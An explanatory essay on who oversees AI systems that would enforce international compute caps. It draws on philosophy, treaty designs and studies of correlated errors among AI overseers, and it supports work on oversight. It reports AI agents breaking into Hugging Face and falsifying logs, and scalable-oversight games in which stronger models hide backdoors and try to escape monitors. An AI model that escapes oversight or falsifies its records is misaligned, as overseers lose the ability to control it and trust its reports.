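# The regress of guardians when a machine enforces international security agreements

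## What a machine enforcer is and why it needs guarding

A machine enforcer is an AI system that polices an agreement between states by detecting breaches, judging them, or carrying out the penalty. No government has announced one. Engineers, lawyers and arms control researchers have designed parts of such a system, mostly because they expect states to want limits on advanced AI but not to trust one another to keep to them.

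The designs raise an old problem in political philosophy. A guardian is any person, body or machine that holds power over others in order to protect them. A guardian can also use that power to hurt them, so they look for an overseer, which is a guardian that checks another guardian. The overseer also holds power, so it seems to need its own overseer, and so on. This is the regress of guardians. It arises for police forces and for inspectorates such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, and it would arise for a machine that could switch off a country's data centres.

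### Four powers

Suppose a group of states agrees to cap the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Training is the automated process that shapes a model from data, and its size can be measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each a single arithmetic step on a chip. The states have a machine enforce the cap. It checks data centres for training runs that exceed it and can shut down a data centre in breach.

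Real proposals contain caps of this sort. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, uses "compute threshold" to mean the quantity of computing power above which a violation becomes possible, so that everything above it needs checking. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose specific numbers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from an American research institute that wants to halt work on AI far beyond human ability. They would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The cap is strict, since they estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, already public in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

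Enforcing the cap takes four separate powers: detecting a breach, judging it, penalising it, and changing the rules.

Detecting means finding out what happened. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this into checking that a state's declared computing is what it claims and checking that there is no undeclared computing, for instance in a hidden data centre. Judging means deciding whether what happened breaks the agreement, and measurements may not be enough to decide that. If a company trains two models at 6 × 10^23 FLOP each and then merges them, a cap of 10^24 FLOP does not settle whether that was one run or two. Penalising, in this example, means carrying out the shutdown.

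The power to change the rules matters because a fixed cap soon becomes too high. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run of 10^22 FLOP would reach the ability that takes 10^24 FLOP today, and the cap would become useless unless someone lowered it.

A machine enforcer needs more oversight with each power it gains. If it only detects possible violations and reports them to governments, a false report can start a dispute, but governments have time to check it against their own intelligence. An overseer then needs little more than access to the evidence. If the machine also judges whether a violation occurred, governments will tend to accept its findings, because the machine saves them no work if they reexamine every one. A state that disputes a finding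 then needs a body that can review the evidence and overturn the finding.

If the machine also imposes the penalty, the harm happens before anyone can object. A machine that checked 1,000 data centres once a day and wrongly ordered a shutdown once in 100,000 checks would close three or four compliant data centres a year, and an overseer that met once a month would be too late to prevent any of the closures.

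Rule changes are less noticeable than detection, judgment and punishment, and more dangerous. An overseer can check the other three against the text of the agreement. For example, if the cap is 10^24 and a run came to 5 × 10^23, shutting it down was wrong. If the machine can change the cap, the overseer has no fixed text to check against. If it can also rewrite the rules on oversight, it may soon end oversight altogether.

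A machine need not gain these powers in this order. One that only carries out shutdowns that humans order has just the power to penalise, but anyone who forges those orders can still shut down every data centre on the list.

### Chips, agents and a treaty without a machine

The most detailed design puts the enforcer inside the hardware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which has access to everything that passes between the AI chip and the outside world. The guarantee processor signs statements about the AI chip's work with a secret key. Statements from many chips can be combined into a claim such as "this model took less than X FLOP to train", without revealing the exact figure or the model. If someone tampers with the enclosure,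 the device wipes the key and can also blow microscopic fuses so that the chip never runs again. Owners might have to install a firmware update every three months or so, or the guarantee processor would block the chip. The design would be open source so that every government could audit it, and the paper presents it as a "trusted third party" between states.

How many of the four powers these chips would hold depends on the settings. In a verification-only version they would only detect, and Petrie and colleagues argue that this would give states no new coercive power. In the version with a built-in ruleset, the chips would also judge and penalise mechanically. The guarantee processor would compare a training run with the rules in its firmware and halt a run that broke them. Governments would still control changes to the rules, since an update would need the signatures of several key states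 or of a large majority of members. Under the compute cap, then, a quorum (the number of guardians that must agree before an action) would set the limit, and the chips would automatically stop a run at 10^24 FLOP. Petrie and colleagues admit that a country that makes its own chips could still leave by making ones without the device.

*Treaty-Following AI* is a legal article about AI agents, software systems that take an instruction in plain language and carry it out by themselves over many steps. The article expects governments to use such agents widely, in logistics, intelligence and war. States would build their agents to follow orders loyally unless an order requires breaching a designated treaty. The article describes this as a self-executing commitment, meaning that after a state signs the treaty, its agents carry out the commitment for it. Under the compute cap, an agent ordered to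 start a run of 10^25 FLOP would refuse.

Such an agent judges, because it has to interpret the treaty itself, either by the ordinary rules of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties or by special rules with an arbitral body behind them. It detects breaches only in the orders it receives. It has nothing to penalise, because refusing an order prevents the breach. Only states can amend the treaty, though an agent that interprets a vague clause the same way a million times comes close to writing it. The weak point is that a state can quietly run an ordinary agent alongside the treaty-following one, or give the order to a person, so some other means of detection is needed for those cases.

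Scher and colleagues leave enforcement to states. Their draft forbids anyone to keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. At the start, human inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips inside those facilities. An Executive Council, with the United States and China as its first members, governs the agreement. Member states respond to a violator first with diplomacy and sanctions, and can then disrupt the project by other means. The draft uses machines only as tools, such as tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips that would reduce the number of inspections. A machine might therefore do part of the detecting, while governments do the rest. Under this arrangement the machine is no longer a guardian to worry about, but the two-member council is, and it can change the thresholds for everyone.

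None of the three goes as far as Consensus-1, a fictional single AI system that the United States and China adopt to enforce a treaty between them.

### Why states might want a machine

One attraction of a machine enforcer is speed. Scher and colleagues concede that under their own plan, a country with many AI chips could decide to flout the agreement and leave the others little time to stop it. Sanctions take months to have an effect, whereas a chip that halts at the cap acts without waiting for governments to meet. Petrie and colleagues add that automatic enforcement would work where deterrence fails, against terrorists who are indifferent to punishment and powerful states that can resist it.

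Secrecy is another reason to use a machine. Monitoring close enough to prove that a state complies can also leak its secrets, which *Treaty-Following AI* describes as a trade-off between security and transparency. Unlike an inspector who has seen a rival's best data centre, a machine can report only whether the state complies and erase everything else it recorded. This works only if its design prevents leaks, which is far from assured for now because engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the technologies that Baker and colleagues describe.

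A machine also has no nationality. Petrie and colleagues point out that a human third party could in principle inspect everyone and report only the verdict, but that it is extremely difficult to find one that all the major powers would trust. Human inspectors have nationalities, and their governments can put pressure on them. But governments can also put pressure on a machine's designers and manufacturers, which removes much of the machine's advantage.

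### Error, capture and aims of its own

A machine enforcer can fail the states under it in three ways. The simplest is error, a wrong result that nobody wanted. Some errors are faults of measurement, like the false shutdowns above. Others come from what a chip cannot measure. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a program that searches a computer system for weaknesses, which runs the same computation whether the user means to repair them or exploit them. A machine can also correctly apply a bad rule. Nobody knows what size of training run produces a dangerous model, as Scher and colleagues say of their own thresholds. A cap can therefore shut down harmless work and let dangerous work through without any malfunction.

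Capture happens when one state or group gains control of a guardian that should serve all. It can happen during design, through hidden flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two American encryption standards, and they think similar flaws in a physical enclosure would be even harder to spot. A hidden flaw in the part of the guarantee processor that handles operating licences might let one bloc restrict another's chips. Capture can also happen openly, if one government gathers enough votes to write the rules. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that a global system for controlling computing power would have "significant potential for abuse", and they mainly propose requiring several major states to approve every rule.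 Baker and colleagues also want several parties to approve any enforcement action.

The third failure, peculiar to machines that learn, is that a model may end up with aims its makers neither chose nor noticed. Training sets the billions of numerical weights that determine how a modern AI model behaves. Scher and colleagues stress that no one can adjust those weights by hand to give the model a particular goal, or say with certainty how it will act in conditions unlike its training. In July 2026 nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide this by falsifying logs, according to the Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that a UN scientific panel described the escape as "one of the clearest real-world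 warnings yet" of a path to losing control. Agents under test are weak evidence about how a treaty enforcer would behave, but the false logs are worrying because an overseer would have to rely on records of that kind.

Some designs are more exposed to these failures than others. A guarantee processor with short, public code can be wrong or captured, but it can't have aims of its own, whereas a treaty-following agent could fail in all three ways. The distinction is less firm than it looks, because Petrie and colleagues imagine AI systems writing the chips' verification software, with at least as much computing power spent on other AI systems that check it. The systems writing the software could introduce aims of their own, and the systems checking it are also guardians that would need guarding.

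### Talks between governments in December 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a compute cap, have so far agreed to talk. In late September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue was under way. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes him as saying that it includes a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents and an exchange of practice on testing advanced models before release. Experts who spoke to VOA, the US international broadcaster, expected notification of incidents but no comprehensive governance. Such a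 channel relies on the state responsible for a problem to detect and report it.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions made with AI and not to let AI start a major operation on its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes the promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has said how anyone would monitor it. Trump has meanwhile said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. The two leaders expect to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

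On 22 September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission went further, calling for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and for a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). China has promoted a World AI Cooperation Organization, which has a planned headquarters in Shanghai and held its first summit in November. Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* reports that delegates there discussed ethics, access to technology and shared expertise, but does not mention inspection. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on responsible AI on 15 December, ahead of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in May 2027. Biometric Update lists the power to enforce among the matters still unsettled.

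## The regress argument, premise by premise

The question of who guards the guardians comes from Juvenal's *Satire 6*, a Roman satire about marriage. Juvenal recalls old friends who advise a husband to lock his wife indoors, and asks who will then "ward the warders", since a cunning wife will begin with them. Many modern editors think that someone else inserted these lines. In 1899 a student found a longer version in an Oxford manuscript, and scholars still dispute who wrote it. In that version the guards share in the wife's affairs, so they have their own reason to keep quiet.

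In both versions the wife corrupts her guards. Juvenal's point is that locking her up is useless. He doesn't propose a second set of guards to watch the first, let alone an endless series. The operator of a data centre with an illegal training run is in the wife's position, and would start by corrupting whoever inspects it.

Plato looks far more trusting in the *Republic*, written some five centuries earlier. Socrates and his companion Glaucon are designing an ideal city. When they discuss drink, Glaucon remarks that it would be absurd for a guardian to need a guard, as a drunken one would. Readers have taken the line for Plato's general view that guardians need no overseer if the city raises them well, which is roughly fair. The city watches candidates from childhood, sets them tasks in which they might forget their duty or be tricked out of it, and exposes them to pain, fear and pleasure.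 A candidate who remains unspoiled is "a good guardian of himself" and may rule.

But when Glaucon assumes that the education works, Socrates won't affirm it. He worries that guardians might turn on the citizens, like sheepdogs that attack the flock, so he adds rules that don't depend on character. Guardians may own nothing beyond necessities, may not handle gold or silver, and must keep their houses and storerooms open to everyone, which is already a form of oversight.

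The regress appears in Kant's 1784 essay *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View*. In the sixth proposition, Kant argues that a human being living among others needs a master, because each person wants laws for everyone and an exemption for himself. The master can come only from the human race, so he needs a master too. Kant thinks replacing one ruler with several elected ones doesn't help, since each will abuse his freedom if nobody above him can force him to obey the law. He concludes that a complete solution is impossible. In the seventh proposition, he applies the problem to states, which he expects to end their wars only by joining a league with a united power over them all.

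A machine enforcer would be a master from outside the human race, which is part of its appeal. It wouldn't have the selfish impulses that Kant blames unless training produced something like them. But people would still build it and sign its updates, and they are the kind of master Kant had in mind.

### Five premises and a loop

Kant assumes that every unsupervised master will abuse his power. The regress needs only the weaker assumption that he could. For an enforcer of agreements between states, it has five premises:

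1. Whoever can coerce states can misuse that power.
2. Whoever can misuse power needs an overseer.
3. An effective overseer has power that it can misuse.
4. Nothing oversees itself.
5. The number of guardians is finite.

"Misuse" here covers any use of power that harms those it should protect, whether the cause is error, capture or a machine's own aims.

The first three premises imply that the machine enforcing the compute cap needs an overseer, such as a review board, that the board needs its own overseer, and so on. If every guardian has the overseer it needs, the chain of oversight must loop back somewhere.

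Suppose there are n guardians, including the machine, and each has an overseer among the others. A list that starts with the machine and follows each guardian with its overseer must repeat a name within its first n + 1 entries, because there are only n guardians (the pigeonhole principle). From the first appearance of that name to the second, each guardian answers to the next, so these guardians form a loop. The loop has at least two members because no guardian oversees itself. If some guardians have several overseers, the same proof works with any one of them chosen for each guardian.

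Suppose there are five guardians: a machine, an inspectorate that audits it, a review board that audits the inspectorate, a council of states that audits the board, and a court that audits the council. The court also needs an overseer, which has to be one of these five. If the council oversees the court, the two check each other, and the board, the inspectorate and the machine form a chain below them. The loop could therefore consist entirely of people, with the machine outside it, checking data centres but no other guardian.

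Even without the premises, the same list shows that any scheme for guarding an enforcer contains at least one of three things: a last guardian, a loop, or an endless chain. Going up the list from the machine, one either reaches a guardian with no overseer, comes to a name that is already on it, or keeps meeting new names without end.

An endless chain of guardians conflicts with the premise that guardians are finite in number. A chain that ends with a last guardian, such as Hobbes's sovereign, conflicts with the premise that whoever can misuse power needs an overseer, unless the last guardian has no power worth misusing. A loop in which guardians oversee one another, as in Madison's rival branches of government, conflicts with none of the five premises.

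The five premises are therefore consistent. The regress becomes a paradox only if we add a sixth premise, that oversight must run strictly downwards, so that no guardian oversees itself even indirectly. People often assume this without stating it, perhaps because they picture oversight as a ladder. The premise has some merit, because in a loop each guardian has some influence over whoever oversees its own overseer and may use it to gain leniency. But this influence weakens a check without necessarily destroying it, so the sixth premise is much less secure than the other five.

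An endless chain of guardians is less absurd if it stretches over time. This year's review board could answer to next year's, and so on without a final board, while the number of guardians at any one moment stays finite. Such a chain deters only people who care what their successors find. Review by a later board also comes too late for a company that lost its data centre last year, and a board that picks its own successors can end the chain whenever it likes.

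### The same three options for beliefs

Ancient sceptics found this pattern in the justification of beliefs. In *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, a Greek handbook of scepticism, Sextus Empiricus sets out five "modes" of argument that lead people to suspend judgement. Philosophers credit them to an earlier sceptic, Agrippa. Three of the modes concern proof. A proof may need a further proof, and so on without end, or the series may stop at an unproved assumption, or the proof may depend on what it should establish.

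Philosophers now call these three outcomes Agrippa's trilemma. Middlebury's *The Agrippan Trilemma*, a college teaching page, traces it to the No Free Lunch Principle, the assumption that whatever justifies a belief must itself be justified. Together, the second and third premises of the regress similarly require that whoever oversees a guardian also have an overseer. The endless proof corresponds to the endless chain of guardians, the bare assumption to a last guardian, and the circular proof to a loop of guardians.

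Sextus objects to bare assumptions because, he argues, if one side may assume something without proof, the other may assume the opposite with equal right. The same objection applies to guardians. If Washington declared its own inspectorate the last guardian on the grounds that its inspectors are honest, Beijing could say the same of its own.

At least part of his objection to circles does not carry over to guardians. A belief can give another belief only the support that it has, so two claims that rest only on each other have no support to give. But one guardian can restrain another without being under restraint itself. Suppose that a shutdown needs approval from both American and Chinese officials. Even if both sides are dishonest, each can block the other's false orders, provided they don't collude, and mutual suspicion may even make them more diligent.

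A second difference is that a sceptic who finds no good stopping point can suspend judgement and carry on with life. But if states suspend judgement about every possible guardian, nobody enforces the cap, which may be worse for them than an imperfect guardian.

Still, oversight consists partly of beliefs, and Agrippa's trilemma applies fully to them. Suppose an auditor certifies that the machine counts operations correctly, and the auditor's only evidence is the log that the machine writes. The audit then gives a reason to trust the machine only if the machine is already trusted. An AI system can falsify a log, as the agents that broke into Hugging Face did. The auditor needs independent evidence, such as a measurement of the electricity that the data centre drew. Mutual checks can work as restraints and still fail as evidence, so a treaty that relies on them needs information from outside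 the loop.

### Testing the premises on the compute cap

The first premise is that whoever can coerce states can misuse that power. This is hard to deny, because it claims only that misuse is possible. For example, a chip that halts every run at 10^24 FLOP can miscount, and someone can tamper with its firmware. The premise doesn't cover a machine that only detects breaches, because such a machine coerces nobody.

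The premise that nothing oversees itself needs a qualification, since a machine can catch random errors by repeating its own measurements. Repeating them can't reveal whether someone has taken control of the machine, because that person would also control the repeat measurements. Plato's guardian of himself would have the same problem if his judgement went wrong, as he would be using that judgement to examine himself. Two copies of one AI model are nominally two guardians, but they would share every flaw that training put into the original.

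The premise that there are finitely many guardians needs little defence. As the economist Hurwicz (2007) writes in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, an infinity of them "is not usually available". The practical limit is low, because anyone overseeing the machine has to understand its hardware and software, and few people do.

It is harder to establish that an effective overseer always has power it can misuse. Suppose a board reads the machine's records every month and publishes a finding on each shutdown, but cannot reverse one. If governments ignore its findings, the board is harmless but ineffective. If they act on them, a false finding can lead them to compensate a violator or suspend a machine that works. The board can also do harm by keeping silent, as Juvenal's guards do. So even an overseer that only publishes findings has power it can misuse if it is effective, and that power grows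 the more readily governments believe it.

This power is smaller than the machine's, however, because a finding has no consequences until governments act on it. If the board publishes its evidence, governments can check it first.

Some writers on AI would not count a board that can only report once a month as an overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, says that overseeing staff need, among other things, authority, such as the ability to halt the system. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) likewise holds that people must be able to monitor an AI agent in real time and override it where necessary, which is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed.

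Giving the board a switch solves that problem and strengthens the third premise. If the board can suspend the enforcer for a week, a state that has captured the board would need only one improper suspension to complete the forbidden run. A data centre that sustains 4 × 10^18 operations a second performs about 2.4 × 10^24 in a week, more than twice the cap.

A switch is also of limited use against irreversible harm. *Regulating AI Agents* warns that emergency stops and rollbacks may fail when agents take irreversible actions. If the penalty for a breach is a temporary halt, a board can lift it. If the machine blows fuses inside the chips, as some designs would allow, neither a switch nor a published finding will restore them. Reversible penalties therefore make a weak overseer more effective without giving it more power.

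### Certainty or lower risk?

The second premise, that whoever can misuse power needs an overseer, is ambiguous. It may mean that nobody should hold power over states without a guarantee against its misuse. An overseer that might itself fail can't provide that guarantee, so it needs an overseer of its own, and no finite chain of overseers is long enough. Overseers who check one another in a loop can't provide it either, since they might collude. On this reading, the premise rules out every human institution as well as the machine.

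The philosopher Onora O'Neill rejected the demand in one of her Reith Lectures for the BBC in 2002. She said there is no complete answer to the question of who will guard the guardians, and that a longer series of guarantees is no better than a short one unless it ends in a source that people trust. In *Accuracy, Independence, and Trust*, O'Neill adds that trust rests on evidence but does not require proof, and that people reasonably trust an institution on some matters but not on others. After years of tests, a government might accept the machine's count of operations in one training run but still refuse to let it decide whether two merged runs count as one.

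The other reading requires only lower risk, so an overseer is worth adding if it prevents more harm than it causes. Let h be the expected yearly harm from a guardian without an overseer, c the share of that harm an overseer would prevent, and k the overseer's yearly cost, including the harm from its mistakes and misuse. The condition is then c × h > k.

Suppose a human reviewer must approve each order from the machine in the earlier example, which wrongly closes an average of 3.65 data centres a year. If the reviewer stops nine in ten of the false orders, compliant operators are spared about 3.3 shutdowns a year. Suppose also that there are two real breaches a year, and that the reviewer wrongly blocks one correct order in twenty. One real breach then escapes every ten years on average. Leaving salaries aside, the reviewer is worth having only if a missed breach is less than about 33 times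 as bad as a false shutdown. Governments that regard a run above the cap as a danger to the whole world would probably think it far worse than that. They would do better to let each shutdown take effect at once and have the reviewer examine it afterwards.

In this version the premise no longer applies to every guardian, so the chain can stop. An overseer for the reviewer could at best prevent the remaining errors, about one false shutdown every three years and one missed breach every ten years. If its drawbacks outweigh that benefit, or it blocks too many of the reviewer's correct decisions, the reviewer can reasonably be the last guardian for this task.

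Weakening the third premise has a similar effect. Suppose an effective overseer always has some power it could misuse, but may have much less than the guardian below it. A reviewer who can only lift shutdowns cannot close anyone's data centre, and a board that can only publish findings about the reviewer has even less power. As power shrinks from one overseer to the next, so does h, but k never falls to zero because every overseer costs something. After a finite number of steps, adding another overseer isn't worth the cost.

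One objection is that power may not shrink at each higher level of oversight. A council that can rewrite the cap, replace the reviewers and switch off the machine has more power than anyone it oversees, and even a small chance of its capture could outweigh the harm from all the machine's false shutdowns. The calculation also needs a value for h. States can estimate the machine's error rate by testing it on runs whose size they already know, but they have no comparable test for the chance that one of them will capture the council. A government deciding whether to submit its data centres to the scheme would have to guess that chance.

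## What each added layer of oversight contributes

A government that can't vouch for any single guardian might still accept a chain of them, in which each layer is an overseer that checks the guardian below. If the aim is lower risk rather than certainty, a few mediocre overseers can do better than one good one. But if they make their mistakes in the same cases, they can be barely better than a single mediocre overseer.

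### Honest, able, and wrong at different times

Suppose several reviewers examine every shutdown the machine enforcer orders under the compute cap, and any one of them can block the order. Trusting the reviewers could mean trusting that they are honest, that they are competent, or that they won't all fail on the same case.

A reviewer who has taken a bribe to approve false shutdowns contributes nothing, but the others can still object. A reviewer who objects dishonestly does more damage, because a state that controls him could protect its own data centres from every lawful shutdown. Requiring several objections to block a shutdown would prevent this, but would let more false orders through. A state that can bribe one reviewer may also be able to bribe the rest. If there is a 5% chance that one state controls every layer, then on average at least 5% of the false orders it wants will go through,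 however many layers there are.

An able reviewer objects to false orders more often than to sound ones, and the larger the difference, the more he contributes. A reviewer who objected at random to 80% of orders would stop 80% of the false ones, but also 80% of the sound ones.

Guardians are independent if the failure of one does not make the failure of another more likely. Nobody can establish this by examining one reviewer alone. Two honest experts may rely on the same faulty log, and a reviewer who reads only the report of the layer below will miss everything that layer missed. Reviewers are also less careful when they know that someone else is checking. If two reviewers rely on each other and each misses 45% of false orders, together they miss about 20%, the same as a single reviewer who misses one in five.

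No layer of oversight has to be trusted completely, but someone needs good grounds for believing that the layers fail independently. Checking each layer's honesty and skill doesn't provide those grounds.

### The arithmetic of layers

Let p be the share of cases in which the enforcer acts wrongly, m the share of those wrongful actions that each layer misses, and n the number of layers. A wrongful action goes uncorrected only if every layer misses it. If the layers are independent, this happens in p × mⁿ of all cases. With p at 10% and m at 20%, one layer leaves 2%, two leave 0.4% and three leave 0.08%.

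Now let b be the share of misses that all layers have in common, perhaps because they rely on the same measurements. The share of wrongs left is then

p[bm + ((1 − b)m)ⁿ].

The term bm covers the wrongs that every layer misses for the same reason, and the other term covers those that each layer misses independently. If b is a tenth, bm is 0.02. For two layers the other term is 0.18², or 0.0324, so about 0.52% of cases (10% × 0.0524) end in an uncorrected wrong. The formula is slightly simplified, and an exact calculation gives 0.53%. More layers shrink only the other term, so the total never falls below 0.2% (10% × 0.02).

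| Layers | Wrongs left, independent layers | Wrongs left, a tenth of misses shared | Sound cases with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 0.52% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.26% | 14% |
| 4 | 0.016% | 0.21% | 19% |

With three layers, shared misses account for about three quarters of the remaining wrongs. Halving b would cut the total from 0.26% to 0.17%, a reduction that no number of extra layers could achieve. Money for a fourth reviewer would be better spent on giving one of the existing three a separate source of evidence.

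The last column assumes that each layer wrongly objects to 5% of sound cases, independently of the others. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them wrong, the first layer catches 80 wrong cases and raises 45 false alarms. The second catches about 15 more, if a tenth of misses are shared, and raises 43 more false alarms. The third catches fewer than three more and raises 41 false alarms, or about 15 for each extra wrong case caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what an objection does. If it triggers a second look within the hour, a false alarm does little harm, but if it cancels the shutdown, a forbidden training run may continue.

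### Do AI overseers fail together?

An enforcer that decides in seconds leaves human reviewers little time, so other AI systems are the obvious candidates to check it. In *Keeping AI Legal*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2016) called such systems "AI Guardians" and argued that auditors, inspectors and police could not keep AI within the law unaided. They thought AI Guardians would intrude less than human inspectors, because the systems would have no interests of their own, and would cost far less. They admitted that they had no new answer to the question of who would guard the AI Guardians, and settled for an off-switch.

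*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for building legal limits into AI agents, gives the overseeing machine a narrower role. The machine would learn from a responsible person's past decisions and could refuse an action, narrow it, or send it to that person, who alone could approve it. The proposal acknowledges that this restates Juvenal's question in technical form.

An overseer with no interests of its own can still have the same blind spots as the machine it oversees. Most of the evidence comes from language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. Random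 choice among the wrong options would have given 13% and 33%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interview their top quarter of applicants. If the firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any firm. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom every firm should reject, so shared errors explain only part of the gap. Overseers, too, may agree because they share errors or because the evidence supports their conclusion.

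Overseers may also overrate machines that resemble them. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine judge models mark, without an answer key, 39 models' answers to 8,707 hard exam questions. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes overlapped with their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65 when the researchers controlled for the models' true accuracy. One judge marked 71% of answers correct for a small model from its own family, but 67% for a more accurate model from another company. Across 130 models, mistakes also grew more alike as ability rose. The researchers measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions and did not establish that it causes the bias.

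Panels of judges are more informative about layers, because they show how much each extra judge adds. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it, or neither. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs, when we would expect fewer than one such pair if their errors were independent. Even when the panel was unanimous, it was right only 91% of the time.

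Kohli converts this overlap into a number of effective votes, k/(1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and φ at 0.39, the panel is equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding similar judges without limit would raise this only to 2.6. The corresponding figures for human annotators were between 4.0 and 5.8, though these may be too high because the annotators' majority also set the answer key. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) gives the general result that adding judges can provide only a limited amount of independent evidence while their errors remain positively correlated.

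Kohli's results suggest that the worked example is optimistic. The average judge was wrong on about 32% of items and all nine were wrong on 5%, so all nine shared about a sixth of the average judge's errors, compared with the tenth assumed above. Pairs of judges shared even more of their errors. If two reviewers each missed 20% of wrong decisions and their misses had a correlation of 0.39, both would miss about 10% of them, rather than 4%. That would leave wrong decisions uncorrected in 1% of cases, about twice the figure in the table.

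Running the same model again adds even less than running a different one. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates. Thirty answers from different models were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers, and thirty from the same model were equivalent to between 1.1 and 1.3.

The rule for combining overseers' judgments also matters. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84% of questions, while the best single model was right on 91%. At least one model was right on 98%. If a single objection sends a case to a person, reviewers can use correct minority answers that a majority vote ignores. The person still has to work out which model is right, and the models' agreement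 is a poor guide.

None of these studies tested a treaty enforcer, and exam questions are a poor substitute for disputed shutdowns. A government can't use these results to estimate b for an enforcer, but they are good reason not to assume that two overseers are independent just because different companies built them.

### Overseers weaker than the machine

The layer formula takes each layer's miss rate as given, but that rate probably rises if the enforcer is much more capable than its overseers. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with games between a Guard and a more capable opponent called Houdini, which tries to escape oversight. The paper measured each model's general strength by its Elo score, a rating from chess in which a player 400 points ahead should win about ten games in eleven.

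The four games were Mafia, in which five villagers look for a hidden killer among them; Debate, in which a judge chooses between two debaters; Backdoor Code, in which one model hides malicious behaviour in a program and another inspects it; and Wargames, in which a simulated AI tries to escape from a fictional company. In Debate and Wargames, stronger Guards did better, while stronger Houdinis gained little. In Backdoor Code, extra ability helped Houdini more than the Guard, mostly because stronger Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked. Those backdoors were no harder to spot than the working ones from weaker Houdinis.

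Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model checked a slightly stronger one, which, once trusted, checked a stronger one still. A builder might vet successive versions of an enforcer this way. With a gap of 400 points between the first Guard and the last Houdini, the best chain would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is less encouraging than it seems, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time.

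Each extra reviewer in a stack is another chance to catch the same false order, so the chance of missing it falls. A chain of successively stronger models works only if every step succeeds, because a dishonest model that passes one check becomes the Guard at the next. The chances of success multiply, so three steps that each succeed 80% of the time will all succeed only 51% of the time.

More steps can still help, because each one covers a smaller gap. Under the Elo formula, if Guards and Houdinis of equal general strength are evenly matched, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps of 200 points succeed only 6% of the time. But if the game gives Guards a 400-point advantage, one step succeeds 50% of the time and two steps succeed 58% of the time. So it makes sense to give an overseer tasks that favour the checker, which probably include comparing a data centre's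 electricity use with its declared computing but not judging whether the enforcer's stated reasons are sincere.

The percentages are not forecasts, because Engels and colleagues instructed their models to deceive, used simple games, tested only single steps, and assumed that the steps don't affect one another.

### Planted violations

Overseers can't discover the errors they share by comparing their judgments. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that, without further assumptions, nobody can identify errors common to all judges from the judges' scores alone. Finding them requires cases whose answers someone already knows. Someone who sets up a case can know its answer without being a better judge than the overseer.

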